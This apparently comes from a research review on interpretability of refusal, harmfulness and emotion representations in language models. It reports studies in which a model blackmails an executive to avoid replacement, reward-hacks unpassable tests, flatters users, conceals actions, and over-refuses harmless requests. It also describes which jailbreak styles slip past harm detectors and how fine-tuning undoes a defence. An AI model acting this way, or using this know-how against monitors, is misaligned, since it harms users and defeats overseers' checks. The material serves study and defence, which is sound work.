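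Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3 8B, an ordinary language model. The Claude agent explained 8 of the 10 components correctly. The GPT-5.4 agent explained 6 correctly and 3 more partly correctly. Because other researchers had already published that circuit, the agents may have known some of the answers.

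## Do models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, researchers found a direction that controls whether a model refuses, and others then used it to measure how harmful a request is. The direction therefore had both a role label, "triggers a refusal", and a subject-matter label, "harmful requests". Later experiments suggest that the role label is more accurate and that models also have a separate direction for harmfulness. How separate the two directions are depends on the model, the layer and the input.

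### One direction with two possible names

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model and used the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end of the prompt as a direction. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

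The name "refusal direction" describes these effects. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this in their paper and noted that the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger". Their results fit either reading, since a model would refuse to give a cake recipe if something had triggered refusal directly, but also if it represented the recipe as dangerous. The prompts they used to find the direction can't distinguish these readings, because chat models usually refuse harmful instructions and answer harmless ones. The average difference between the two sets of prompts therefore mixes harmfulness with refusal.

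Studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, gave an early hint that models might represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reported that the most effective jailbreaks strongly reduced a model's internal signal of harmfulness, but some types reduced it much less than others. A jailbreak that works while this signal stays high presumably acts on something else.

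### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases in which chat models answer a plainly worded harmful instruction or refuse a harmless one.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt. The second position comes slightly later because chat software adds a few special tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. The model can draw on the full instruction at both positions. They chose these positions after noticing that models refused harmful instructions much less often when those special tokens were missing.

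For each position, they computed the center of two clusters, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to:

| Exception | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
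| Harmless, but refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, the activations group by whether the instruction is harmful, regardless of whether the model goes on to refuse it. At the end of the prompt, they group by whether the model will refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, adds that neighboring positions were also tried. Only at the last instruction token did both the harmful instructions that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused group by harmfulness in every model.

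The post also raises an objection to the second half of this finding. Perhaps the activations at the end of the prompt still represent harmfulness, but the model has misjudged the exceptions. It would then answer a harmful instruction because it had wrongly classed the instruction as harmless, and the clusters would look the same.

The first half also has a problem, because activations at the last instruction token are likely to reflect which token that is. If most harmful examples end without punctuation and most harmless ones end in a question mark, a direction that separates the two sets may partly detect question marks, and clustering alone can't rule this out.

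### The reply inversion test

The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which comes from the end of the prompt, is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This low value doesn't show that the two directions are independent, because intervening on one direction can change the effect of another even when they are orthogonal, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025).

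Steering doesn't immediately separate them either, since adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues needed a situation in which treating a request as harmful and producing a refusal would lead to opposite answers. They call their solution the reply inversion task:

1. Take a harmless request, such as help with making a cake, and present it as something a user wants.
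2. Ask whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Record the answer without steering, which for the cake is "No".
4. Add one of the two directions and ask again.

A model may normally open with a word like "Certainly" when it complies and with something negative when it refuses. The added question reverses this link by making "Certainly" the right answer for a harmful request. A direction that makes the model treat the cake request as harmful should therefore change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a direction that only promotes the language of refusal should leave it at "No".

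The researchers ran the test on harmful requests too. In that case, they subtracted the harmfulness direction and added the refusal direction.

| Request | Without steering | Steering with harmfulness | Steering with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

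The table shows typical answers, though individual requests varied. The harmfulness direction changed the answer in both rows, as expected if it represents harmfulness. Adding it leads to a refusal after an ordinary request but to "Certainly" in this task, which is hard to explain if the direction simply promotes certain words. A direction that detected only final punctuation would be unlikely to produce either response.

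For the refusal direction, the second row is the better evidence. The answer about the cake stayed "No", but it would also have done so if the steering had had no effect. With a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer to whether the request could cause harm from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have left the answer as "Certainly".

### Is "No" a refusal?

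A reader of the LessWrong post questioned the word "refusal" in this experiment. The "refusal rate" was the share of replies containing stock phrases such as "Sorry" in the ordinary steering tests, but the share of "No" answers in the inversion task. A model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declining to. The reader argued that the refusal direction therefore failed to cause a refusal here, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusals at all.

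One of the researchers confirmed that the figure counted "No" answers and replied that "refusal" was mainly a functional name. Steering with the direction leads the model to decline or to produce other words with a negative meaning, depending on the context. This effect is shallower than what the reader had called a true refusal. The researcher expected that, without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still say something like "No".

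This exchange supports narrowing the role label from "decides to refuse" to "promotes negative replies", which covers both the apologies and the "No" answers. "Decides to refuse" implies a choice between helping and not helping, and the inversion task provides no evidence for that. We could also have predicted the result for harmful requests from the narrower label, whereas that result is strange if the direction represents a decision to withhold help.

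The labels "harmfulness" and "refusal" may also each cover more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. The single harmfulness direction is therefore partly an average over different kinds of harm. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that work independently of one another, so "mediated by a single direction" describes a direction that is sufficient to control refusals but may not be the only one.

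Some representation of harm may exist before a model learns to refuse. The exploratory LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* extracted harmfulness directions from different stages of training OLMo, an open model. Steering the finished chat model with directions from late in pretraining had modest effects of the expected kind, but directions from any later stage were much more effective. Later training could be strengthening an existing representation, or changing the geometry so that earlier directions fit less well.

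### Latent Guard

A monitor can detect harmful prompts by reading a model's activations directly if those activations still represent harm after a jailbreak has suppressed refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally moved activations at the end of the prompt towards the cluster for instructions the model answers. At the last token of the instruction, however, activations for some of the same prompts remained clearly on the harmful side.

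They turned this into a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which cluster its activations at that position are closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. They tested both on successful jailbreaks, harmful instructions that the model had answered, and harmless instructions that it had refused.

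Latent Guard's biggest advantage over Llama Guard 3 was on jailbreaks that use persuasion. With Qwen2 as the underlying model, Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also did particularly well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. The two detectors were closer on other types of prompt. Every persuasion prompt in this test was harmful, so these figures are detection rates, and the tests on harmless requests are needed to show that Latent Guard doesn't reach such figures by flagging everything.

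Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This changed the models' refusals, but the activations at the last instruction token still largely separated harmful from harmless instructions. The result also supports the claim that models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. The detector could therefore keep working after someone had trained the refusals away.

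Later detectors use more of the network. *LLM Safety From Within* describes one called SIREN, which uses linear probes to select neurons in many layers and then combines those neurons' activations. It outperformed open guard models on several benchmarks with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. Like any probe, SIREN can detect harmful content using information that the model doesn't use.

### Jailbreaks that weaken the harm signal

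*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions layer by layer and found that they are separate in only some layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, they nearly coincide around layer 12, so studying that layer alone would give little reason to distinguish them. They move apart in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28.

The directions do not merge this way in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5 7B. Their cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Oddly, when Chua and colleagues compared five model families at one selected layer each, they listed Qwen and Mistral as having the most entangled directions, and Llama and Gemma as having the cleanest separation.

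They then measured prompts from three kinds of successful jailbreak. One kind asks the model to adopt a persona, another rewords the request to look innocent, and the third disguises it as a programming task. In layer 27 of Llama, each kind had a different signature:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | active | suppressed |
| Rewording | suppressed | active |
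| Disguise as code | suppressed | suppressed |

Persona prompts reduced the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, as Zhao and colleagues described. But reworded prompts had a lower harm reading than ordinary harmless ones, and prompts disguised as code had harm and refusal readings similar to those of harmless ones. A detector that reads harmfulness at the last instruction token would probably miss many reworded or code-disguised prompts.

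The middle row is also a problem for the idea that the refusal direction causes refusal, because the direction was active and the model complied anyway. Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but their own result for rewording doesn't fit this. In Qwen, persona prompts and reworded prompts both had moderate to high readings on both directions, and those attacks worked too. High activity along the refusal direction at the end of a prompt evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. Deliberately adding the direction may produce refusals more reliably because the added amount is larger, or because it acts in a layer where it has more influence.

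### Harm signals in the reply

Chua and colleagues also looked for the two directions in the text that the model writes. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed:

harmfulness direction = mean(harmful replies) − mean(harmless replies)

refusal direction = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful replies)

The first difference is between replies that both comply but differ in content. The second is between refusals and harmful replies to the same requests. The researchers obtained these harmful replies by removing the original refusal direction. Each contrast therefore holds one of the two factors roughly constant, which the original sets of harmful and harmless prompts could not do.

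Reworded prompts had not registered as harmful, but replies to them grouped with other harmful replies, as did replies to persona prompts. Replies to requests disguised as code had a weaker signal, between those of harmful and harmless replies. Chua and colleagues plotted each group at the token where its reading peaked, which probably makes the signals look somewhat stronger than they usually are. Even so, a monitor that also reads the reply could catch some jailbreaks that a prompt-only monitor would miss.

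The refusal direction was also active in many of the harmful replies. Chua and colleagues suggest that it activates too late to change a reply the model has already begun.

### Training the two signals to rise together

HARC stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. It fine-tunes a model so that harmful content produces high readings on both directions, at the prompt and in the reply. For the prompt, it uses two cosines:

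p_harm = cos(activation at the last instruction token, harmfulness direction)

p_ref = cos(activation at the end of the prompt, refusal direction)

For a harmful prompt, the loss is

L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both readings should reach. If m were 0.5, a prompt with readings of 0.6 and 0.1 would add 0 + 0.4 to the loss, so training would push up only the refusal reading. For a harmless prompt, the loss is

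L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

which penalises any positive reading. The same two formulas apply to the reply, with the reply's own directions.

The training objective has two more terms. One trains the model to write explicit refusals to harmful requests, and the other keeps its word predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's. Chua and colleagues apply the method to up to four layers where harmfulness and refusal are well separated and where each direction is similar in the prompt and the reply. Because training changes the activations, they recompute the directions every 200 steps and mix 30% of the new directions with 70% of the old ones.

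Training raises both readings on the same prompts, which links the harmfulness and refusal directions only indirectly, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge. No term directly rewards the link. Even so, after training, the cosine between the two directions was much higher in the treated layers and stayed high in the layers after them.

The table compares HARC with some of the alternatives it was tested against. All figures are percentages. "Jailbreaks" is the average success rate of four kinds of attack, and the next column is the success rate of requests disguised as code. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests refused on two benchmarks, XSTest and CoCoNot. Capability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction-following and conversation.

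| Model and training | Jailbreaks | Disguised as code | Over-refusal (XSTest / CoCoNot) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Original | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 / 7.4 | 66.8 |
| Training on refusals only | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 / 27.5 | 64.7 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 6.7 | 15.7 | 48.8 / 22.1 | 64.5 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 29.5 | 87.8 / 80.5 | 55.1 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 / 8.1 | 67.0 |
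| **Qwen-2.5 7B** | | | | |
| Original | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 / 9.4 | 71.4 |
| Training on refusals only | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 / 40.9 | 63.0 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 32.4 | 39.7 | 16.5 / 15.4 | 70.3 |
| RepBend | 1.9 | 2.5 | 100 / 100 | 46.2 |
| HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 / 4.2 | 71.7 |

HARC made jailbreaks between four and five times less likely to succeed, with no loss of average capability. Over-refusal fell on three of the four measures and rose slightly on the other. In Chua and colleagues' table, RepBend, which also reshapes activations, stopped more attacks than HARC on both Llama and Qwen, and DPO did on Llama, although they sometimes describe HARC as the most robust method they tested. But on Qwen, RepBend refused every harmless request in both benchmarks, so its robustness there is of little use. HARC's advantage is that it reduces successful attacks while refusing few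 harmless requests.

It is less clear how much of this comes from linking the directions. Chua and colleagues trained HARC and the refusals-only model on the same data, and say the comparison isolates the effect of the coupling loss. But the refusals-only model also lacked the term that keeps predictions on harmless requests stable. That term could account for much of the difference in over-refusal and capability.

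The gains were small for requests disguised as code. Their success rate fell from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues argue that these requests are nearly at right angles to both directions, so the loss has almost no gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient of a cosine with respect to the activation is largest at right angles. A more likely reason is that the training prompts didn't resemble disguised code, so raising the readings on those prompts had little effect on these requests. Chua and colleagues also propose including examples of disguised code when computing the directions. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, HARC lowered the success rate of these requests more, from 68.8% to 24.2%.

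Chua and colleagues found that someone with access to the weights could undo HARC's protection by retraining the model on roughly 160 harmful examples. They suggest that changes confined to a small part of the activation space preserve capability but are also easier to reverse. They didn't test HARC against prompts designed by attackers who know about the method.

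## What do a model's emotion representations do?

Researchers usually name a direction after the texts they used to find it. A direction called "desperate" may be active in stories about desperate people and have no other role. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026), a team at Anthropic found 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 production model, and tested how they affect the model's choices. The team concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behavior modelled on how people act when they feel an emotion, but did not claim that the model feels anything.

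### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories about characters feeling each emotion. For every emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behavior, dialogue and circumstances.

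They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. Each emotion's vector is a difference in means, the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions.

These vectors also responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded the model's activations on neutral dialogues, found the main directions along which those activations vary (enough to cover half the variance), and removed those directions from every emotion vector. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

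On other documents, including web text and chat logs, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The logit lens showed that the tokens each vector promotes also fit its emotion. The "desperate" vector promotes "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely". Unlike the business-and-war feature, each of these vectors promotes tokens on the same subject as the text that activates it.

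The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and the prompts differed only in the dose. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has no training as an assistant, and checked where the vectors peak. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the most activating token in 47,274 documents was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Many of the numerals were in placeholders such as "NAME_1" that replaced people's names in conversations. Among the top documents, 148 contained the emotion word, but the peak fell on that word in only 9. Random directions peaked on contentless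 tokens even more often, and the passages around the emotion vectors' peaks generally fitted the emotion. The exceptions were "desperate" and "surprised", for which most of the top passages had no relevant emotional content. A patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both. This is a little worrying because "desperate" is the vector with the most striking effects in Claude.

The arrangement of the vectors resembles the one psychologists find in human ratings of emotion words. The main axis separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions (valence), and the next separates intense from quiet ones (arousal). In Claude, these axes correlated with human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66. Hollowell's figures for Gemma were 0.72 and 0.67, although the arousal axis appeared reliably only with the full set of 171 emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) recovered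 valence in two smaller open models, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Correlations for arousal reached 0.41 to 0.45 with stories written by one of the models, but no more than 0.21 with stories by the other.

This geometry is weak evidence that a model uses the vectors. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token vectors before any layer had processed them, so some of the structure does not come from the layers' processing. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves treat the geometry as a sanity check.

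### What the vectors represent at each point in a text

The same vector can carry different information in different layers. In two test prompts, a user says that things have been "really hard" or "really good" in their marriage, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In Claude's early layers, the two versions differed mainly at the word "hard" or "good". In the late layers, the difference persisted through the description of the party, and the "happy" vector was much more active in the "good" version just before the reply.

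Negation gave a similar result. In the early layers, an emotion word activated its vector whether users said they felt the emotion or said they didn't. By the late layers, the activation had dropped almost to zero when users said they didn't feel it. In another prompt, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector became active in the late layers even though the user's tone was cheerful.

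Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers reflect the emotional tone of the words present, while later layers represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce. This resembles the shift from input features to output features that Arad and colleagues found in Gemma-2. The shift may happen at a different depth in other models. Van der Ben and colleagues found that valence emerged only in the second half of Apertus-8B. In Gemma-4-E4B, valence peaked at layer 16 of 42 and, with one of the two sets of stories, had almost vanished by layer 18. Someone who followed the two-thirds rule and looked for valence around layer 28 of that model could easily miss it.

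The position at which the emotion vectors are measured also matters. The Anthropic team wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express, such as a user announcing that they have put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The team measured the vectors at the end of the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant", and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Values at the colon correlated with those in the reply at r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for the end of the user's message. The colon has no emotional content, so its activations must come from the model's processing of the earlier text. Eight prompts is a small sample, and the colon's closeness to the reply may explain some of the difference, but the result fits the idea that the model prepares the tone of its answer before writing it.

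The model uses the same emotion vectors for different characters. To test this, the researchers generated dialogues for which they chose the human's and the assistant's emotions independently, then extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other person's. The two sets were nearly at right angles, but each was almost the same whichever speaker was the assistant. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" also gave much the same vectors. An active "desperate" vector during the assistant's turn therefore suggests that desperation is relevant to what the assistant is saying. During the user's turn, it usually concerns the user.

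The vectors probably come from pretraining, when the model learns to predict text about all kinds of people. Later training made the vectors for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active before the model replies, and those for "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The comparison applied the same vectors to the base model and the finished model, so it assumes that the vectors' meaning didn't change during training.

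### The probe for lasting emotional states

A person who gets bad news stays sad while talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similar state in the model that could be read at every token, even where the emotion wasn't relevant. They generated dialogues in which a character's emotion was openly expressed, hidden, or unrelated to the conversation, and trained a logistic probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

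| Character's emotion | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | 71.3 |
| Hidden | 76.0 |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | 38.6 |
| Unexpressed, while writing a story | 76.0 |
| Unexpressed, while discussing other people | 82.6 |

When the team ran the probe on natural documents, its activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The team suspects that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Such quirks would have raised its score on both the training and test dialogues, since they came from the same set. Someone who saw only those scores might well have concluded that the probe detected hidden emotions.

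The failure doesn't rule out a lasting state. The model could store one in a nonlinear form, or leave it in the attention heads' records of earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed. An apparently steady mood over a conversation may also be the same emotion concept activating repeatedly.

### Do the vectors affect preferences?

To test whether these representations have a functional role, the researchers began with the model's stated preferences. They offered Claude pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They also asked the model about each activity separately and measured how strongly the emotion vectors were active on the words describing it. Activities that activated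 the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

They then added emotion vectors to the descriptions of half the activities and repeated the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, those whose activation had correlated more positively with preference also tended to raise scores more when added (r = 0.85).

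Detection and steering agree much better here than they did for invented places or risk-taking. But the intervention was strong, at half the average size of the residual stream. It also acted on the words that describe the option, so part of the effect could come from how the model reads them. If the "hostile" representation is added while the model reads "format data into tables", the model may treat the task as hostile and avoid it for that reason.

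Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, tried to reproduce the result on Llama 3.1 8B with a full set of 205,200 stories and found similar correlations between the vectors and preferences. But steering with only 3 of 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction, and the effects of steering were almost exactly opposite to those correlations (r = −0.962). The effects were also very small. Adding "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points and adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7, on a scale where the average scores of the most and least preferred categories were 689 points apart.

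Hong suggests that Llama's safety training causes the reversal, because positive emotions made the model reject unsafe activities more firmly. But in Hong's earlier trial on the same model, which used fewer emotions and stories, all 10 vectors tested worked in the expected direction, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Hong also steered at a single layer, whereas the Anthropic team steered across several. The reversal may therefore depend on how the vectors were made and applied. Whatever the cause, a correlation that strong can coexist with almost no practical effect.

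Other experiments on open models also give mixed results. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behavior in models from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, sometimes with side effects such as Chinese words in a Qwen model's output. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion directions instead of steering with them. They extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models. Probes that used only these directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing the directions lowered the models' own accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removals of matched size. On film reviews, the extra losses were only about 0.6 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The emotion directions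 contain a lot of information about sentiment, but these models seem to use them only slightly when classifying sentiment.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The most consequential tests concern misbehavior. In the blackmail scenario, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the released model readily recognises the scenario as a test and so doesn't blackmail anyone.

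In a closely related scenario, the "desperate" vector rose sharply when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It was also active later, while the model considered its own options and decided on blackmail. The team also ran six versions of the prompt 50 times each. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" and lower "calm" values before the reply began.

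To study reward hacking, which means passing a test by cheating, the researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one task, the model had to write a function that adds up a list faster than Python can. All the test lists happened to increase in equal steps, so the model could pass with a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists.

The table gives the share of runs in which the model misbehaved. Strengths are fractions of the size of the residual stream.

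| Test and strength | Vector | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, 0.05 | desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, 0.05 | calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Adding up a list, 0.05 | desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Adding up a list, 0.05 | calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Seven programming tasks, 0.1 | desperate | about 5% | – | about 70% |
| Seven programming tasks, 0.1 | calm | about 65% | – | about 10% |

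The blackmail figures are for a single scenario. Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), instead gives 22% as the rate across a set of scenarios.

These effects are large, reverse when the steering does, and appear in two unrelated kinds of task, which shows that the vectors can control the behavior. The effects are weaker evidence of how much the vectors contribute without steering. The subtraction results provide some support, since subtracting some of the "desperate" vector eliminated blackmail in that scenario.

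The third behavior was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. For example, one user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift", and with "loving" subtracted, it disagreed more bluntly. Adding the "calm" vector therefore has mixed effects on safety, since it reduces blackmail and cheating but increases sycophancy.

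### Where the labels mislead

At moderate strength, the emotion labels predict the effects of steering quite well. At higher strength, they can mislead, partly because of what the tests count. When the researchers subtracted "calm" at a strength of 0.1, the model often skipped the blackmail and emailed the whole company about the affair. The grading didn't count this as blackmail, since the model made no threat and gave the executive no chance to prevent the disclosure. The blackmail rate alone therefore understates the harm.

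Steering toward "angry" had a similar problem. Blackmail became more common up to a strength of about 0.025 and then declined, because at high strength the model's responses were so furious that it exposed the affair instead of planning blackmail.

Some effects are difficult to guess from the labels. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently by removing the model's hesitation. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced it, so whether an emotion is pleasant doesn't alone determine its effect. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) found that steering with either "calm" or "desperate" raised an AI agent's score on a task by about two percentage points, even though the two vectors point in partly opposite directions.

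A vector can also change what the model does without changing how it sounds. With the "calm" vector subtracted, the model cheated on the list task and wrote with capital letters and exclamations. With the "desperate" vector added, it cheated just as often, but its reasoning read as methodical and showed no clear signs of emotion. "Makes drastic shortcuts more likely" therefore describes the "desperate" vector's role there better than "writes in a desperate tone", though the better description covers only the situations tested.

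### Emotions or situations?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the vectors are better described as representations of emotion concepts than as functional emotions. They accept the subject-matter label but reject the role that "functional emotion" suggests to a psychologist. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. The two psychologists see no comparable reorganisation in Claude, where the vectors influence the output much as any other feature of the context does.

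This disagreement is partly about definitions, because the Anthropic team defines functional emotions by their effects on expression and behavior. Experiments could also test part of it. Goldenberg and Gross point out that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but the attention weights still depend on the text. Researchers could add the "desperate" representation and measure whether the model's attention heads concentrate on threats or deadlines.

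Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions the subject-matter label as well. On this view, the "desperate" vector may track a situation, such as an agent running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperation would capture them too. Steering with the vector would then act on the model's representation of the situation, for which the emotion is a proxy.

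Peiris cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model tried to prove something unprovable, the "desperate" vector became more active during the honest attempts and less active when the model settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then became more active as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this pattern fits a representation of whether a way forward exists better than it fits an emotion. But people also feel relieved when they find a way out, even a bad one, so the pattern fits both readings. The tests of destructive actions are better evidence for Peiris's view. In those tests, negative emotion vectors and vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism both made the model more careful. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a cautious, risk-aware context.

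Peiris misreads the evidence in one argument, stating that adding "desperate" changed the tone of the output but not the behavior. The reward-hacking experiment showed the reverse.

To decide between the two readings, Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. Anthropic's published analysis of those episodes used SAE features, including several related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors did not change while those features were active, monitoring the emotion vectors would miss a dangerous kind of behavior. That would show that the vectors' coverage is incomplete, but "desperate" could still be the right name for the vector with that label.

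The original stories can't show which name is right either. The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, which removes some differences in situation, but the circumstances within a topic still varied. In one published "desperate" story, the character has already lost his job and his wife, while in the "calm" ones, people get disappointing news and carry on with their work. Stories about calm people with no way out, and desperate people with plenty of options, would separate the emotion from the situation.

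## Which description better predicts behavior when inputs change?

Researchers usually describe a component from one set of texts and then rely on the description for others. New texts also help them choose between two descriptions that fit the old ones equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may represent a person's gender directly or use the person's profession as a proxy. Both readings hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and researchers can decide between them only with data for which the two readings predict different results.

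A description can fail on new inputs for several reasons. The label may have been wrong or too broad from the start. A probe may have learned a surface cue, such as a question mark, that happened to appear with the concept in the training texts. Or the model may process the new inputs differently, so a description that was correct no longer applies. This happened to the three-step algorithm for the name circuit when both names were repeated.

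Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide the most direct evidence that knowing a component's role helps predict behavior. They asked whether a quantity that a model has been shown to use can be used to predict when the model will make a mistake.

### Matching an algorithm to activations

Huang and colleagues start with an algorithm that other researchers have proposed for a task. In their version of the name task, Mary and John are working at a school, John decides to give someone a book, and the model has to give the name that isn't repeated, Mary. The algorithm computes whether that name came first or second in the opening list, then outputs the name at that position. The position is a causal variable, a quantity that the algorithm computes on the way to its answer.

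Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the place where the model stores this quantity. It searches for a subspace, a limited set of directions in the activations at one layer and token, using pairs of prompts such as these:

- Base prompt: Mary and John are working, and John gives. The answer is "Mary" and the position is "first".
- Source prompt: Tom and Anna are working, and Tom gives. The answer is "Anna" and the position is "second".

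DAS takes the base activation and replaces only the part that lies in the subspace with the same part of the source activation:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are the directions of the subspace, and QᵀQ keeps the part of a vector that lies along them. The model then completes the base prompt using r_new. If the subspace contains only the position, the model should answer "John", the second name in the base sentence. "John" is not the correct answer to either prompt, so a subspace that encoded the name "Anna" instead of the position would fail the test.

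Training adjusts Q over thousands of pairs to make the algorithm's answer as likely as possible, without changing the model's weights. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gives the algorithm's answer after the swap. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues found the position in a 256-dimensional subspace, around layers 9 to 12, at the end of the repeated name's second occurrence. In GPT-2, the heads active at the same point in the sentence also passed on a position rather than a name.

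DAS is a form of activation patching in which the directions to patch are learned, so training could result in directions that act through a normally dormant pathway. A useful check is to test whether the directions predict the model's real mistakes, since a normally dormant pathway is unlikely to help much in predicting them.

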